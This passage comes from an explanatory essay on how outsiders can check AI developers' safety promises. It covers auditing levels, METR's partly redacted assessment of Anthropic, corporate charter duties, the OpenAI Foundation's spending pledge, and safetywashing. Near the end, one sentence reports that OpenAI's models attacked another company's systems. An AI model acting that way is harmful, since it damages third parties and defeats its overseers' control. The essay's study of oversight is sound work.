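Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best of current practice. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system. Level 2 requires more access to confidential information and covers risks across the whole company. At level 3 the auditor takes less on trust, and at level 4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of the most advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider levels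 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

A check on the 20% promise would depend on the level of the audit. A level 1 auditor might confirm only that OpenAI's published figure matched a summary the company had prepared. At level 2, the auditor could examine budgets and logs, and interview the researchers whose requests managers had refused. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to see how compute is allocated. To rule out a hidden cluster or altered logs, an auditor would need something close to level 4. Electricity bills and suppliers' invoices could help, because the developer does not write them.

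The proposal also addresses the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's factory audits, where plants chose and paid their auditors. It calls for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, a body to oversee auditors, and urgent study of other ways to pay them. Some contributors work for organisations that already assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably gain work if companies adopted the plan. That is a reason to test the proposal carefully, although these contributors also know best what access they have lacked.

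### What METR saw at Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, carried out one of the most thorough outside assessments of an AI developer, to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models improve very quickly may have less time to make them safe. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. The researchers interviewed Anthropic's employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

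METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

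Readers of the public version can check part of the argument. On an index that combines many tests, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader with only this evidence could not rule out that the acceleration was small. To accept a figure of about two, the reader has to trust METR's judgement of the evidence that Anthropic removed.

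The access still produced information that outsiders could not have found. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. From one indicator in the private report, METR calculated 1.97. The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic thought its estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but it did not show readers how close the figure was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed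 the company's early warning threshold.

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. Anthropic gave METR extensive access again a few months later, which is modest evidence that the company was not looking for a lenient reviewer. However, no rule would stop Anthropic from refusing access next time.

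The redactions have already caused a dispute with legislators. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the METR report. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She broadly agrees with METR's conclusions but refuses to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a redacted audit and give the full one to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators. A parliamentary committee is not a regulator and usually publishes the evidence it receives, so Anthropic's refusal is easier to defend than a refusal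 to a regulator would be, although no regulator had a duty to check METR's work.

The objection that disclosure would help competitors would be weaker for a figure on safety compute. The evidence at Anthropic concerned how the company improves its models, whereas a yearly percentage for alignment research would give rivals little to copy. METR's access to training compute data also shows that a developer can share such data with outsiders.

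OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first assessors, who will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI has set rules for on-site access, talks with employees, conflicts of interest, publication and disputes. The assessors would be well placed to confirm the 20% figure for monitoring, and OpenAI could ask them to check the 2023 promise before it expires.

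### Charters and the law of Delaware

Some promises concern the purpose of a whole company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and OpenAI's operating business became one in October 2025. The directors of such a company must weigh the public benefit named in its charter against shareholders' returns, and must consider the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The company must report to its shareholders on its objectives and its progress towards them at least every two years.

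These duties are weaker than they sound. Unless the charter requires more, the company does not have to publish the statement, use an outside standard or have anyone check it. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Using nearly all of a company's compute for products would probably meet this test, because the directors could say that product income pays for safety research.

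Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance, even though the company exists partly for their benefit. Only shareholders can, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion of stock. If Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, a small group of concerned investors could afford to bring a case for the first time, though courts would still apply the lenient test for directors' decisions.

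OpenAI has further obligations because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls its business. State attorneys general supervise charities, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before they allowed the 2025 restructuring. On matters of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. This is stricter than the ordinary balancing duty, and officials can enforce it without owning shares. They would still have to find out what the directors had decided and why, and a safety decision may not appear in public records.

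### The OpenAI Foundation's money

A spending pledge is easier to check than a charter. After the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation held shares in the company worth about $130 billion. It committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI. In December 2025 it announced grants from a separate community fund, totalling $40.5 million, to 208 nonprofits. Even if these grants counted towards the pledge, they would be about 0.16% of it.

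Two months is too short to judge a pledge of that size, and a charity that spent billions in its first weeks would probably waste much of the money. In March 2026 the Foundation said that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At that rate, spending the $25 billion would take 25 years. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be $6.5 billion on $130 billion. That rule does not apply to public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as one.

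Outsiders can check the spending without the Foundation's cooperation because US charities must file a yearly tax return that the public can read. An officer signs it under penalty of perjury, and it lists the organisations in the United States that received more than $5,000. Researchers used this kind of second record to test electric utilities' claims. But with extensions, the return for 2026 may not be due until November 2027.

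A charity can announce a grant that it will pay over five years, or count an investment in a company towards its pledge, so a checker should record announcements, signed grants and payments separately. Grants for cancer research would fulfil part of the health pledge but would not show whether OpenAI's own models are safe.

### Is safetywashing like greenwashing?

People who use the word safetywashing argue that AI developers have the same incentives as polluters. Customers, regulators and job applicants prefer a company that seems careful, safety work takes time and money, and outsiders cannot easily see how much of it the company does. OpenAI's case fits this argument well. The company gained publicity in 2023 by promising its safety team a specific amount of compute, then, according to Kahn's sources, refused the team's requests for it. If the sources are right, the promise was an example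 of symbolic management.

The usual reply is that emissions have an agreed unit and safety does not. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whichever company emits it, and engineers can calculate emissions from the fuel burned. There is no comparable calculation for the safety of an AI model. Researchers can count harmful answers in a test, but the developer often chooses the test, and the model may behave differently outside it. Many definitions of greenwashing require a company's record to be worse than its advertising, and outsiders cannot show this about a developer's safety record without a way to measure it.

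This reply holds for claims that a model is safe, but not for promises about resources. Accelerator-hours and dollars can be counted, so a promise to spend them can be false in the same way as a promise to replenish water. Environmental figures also needed decades of rule-making before they were comparable, and companies still report two very different totals for the same electricity. Developers could similarly agree on what counts as alignment research, although they would have to revise the definition often because the research changes quickly.

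Safety figures are also harder to interpret than emissions figures. Lower emissions are better for the climate, other things being equal, but a higher safety budget can mean that a company is more careful or that its models have become more dangerous. OpenAI introduced its costly monitoring after its models attacked another company's systems. Similarly, a power station that burns the dirtiest coal may spend the most on filters, but that spending alone doesn't show that its air is cleaner.
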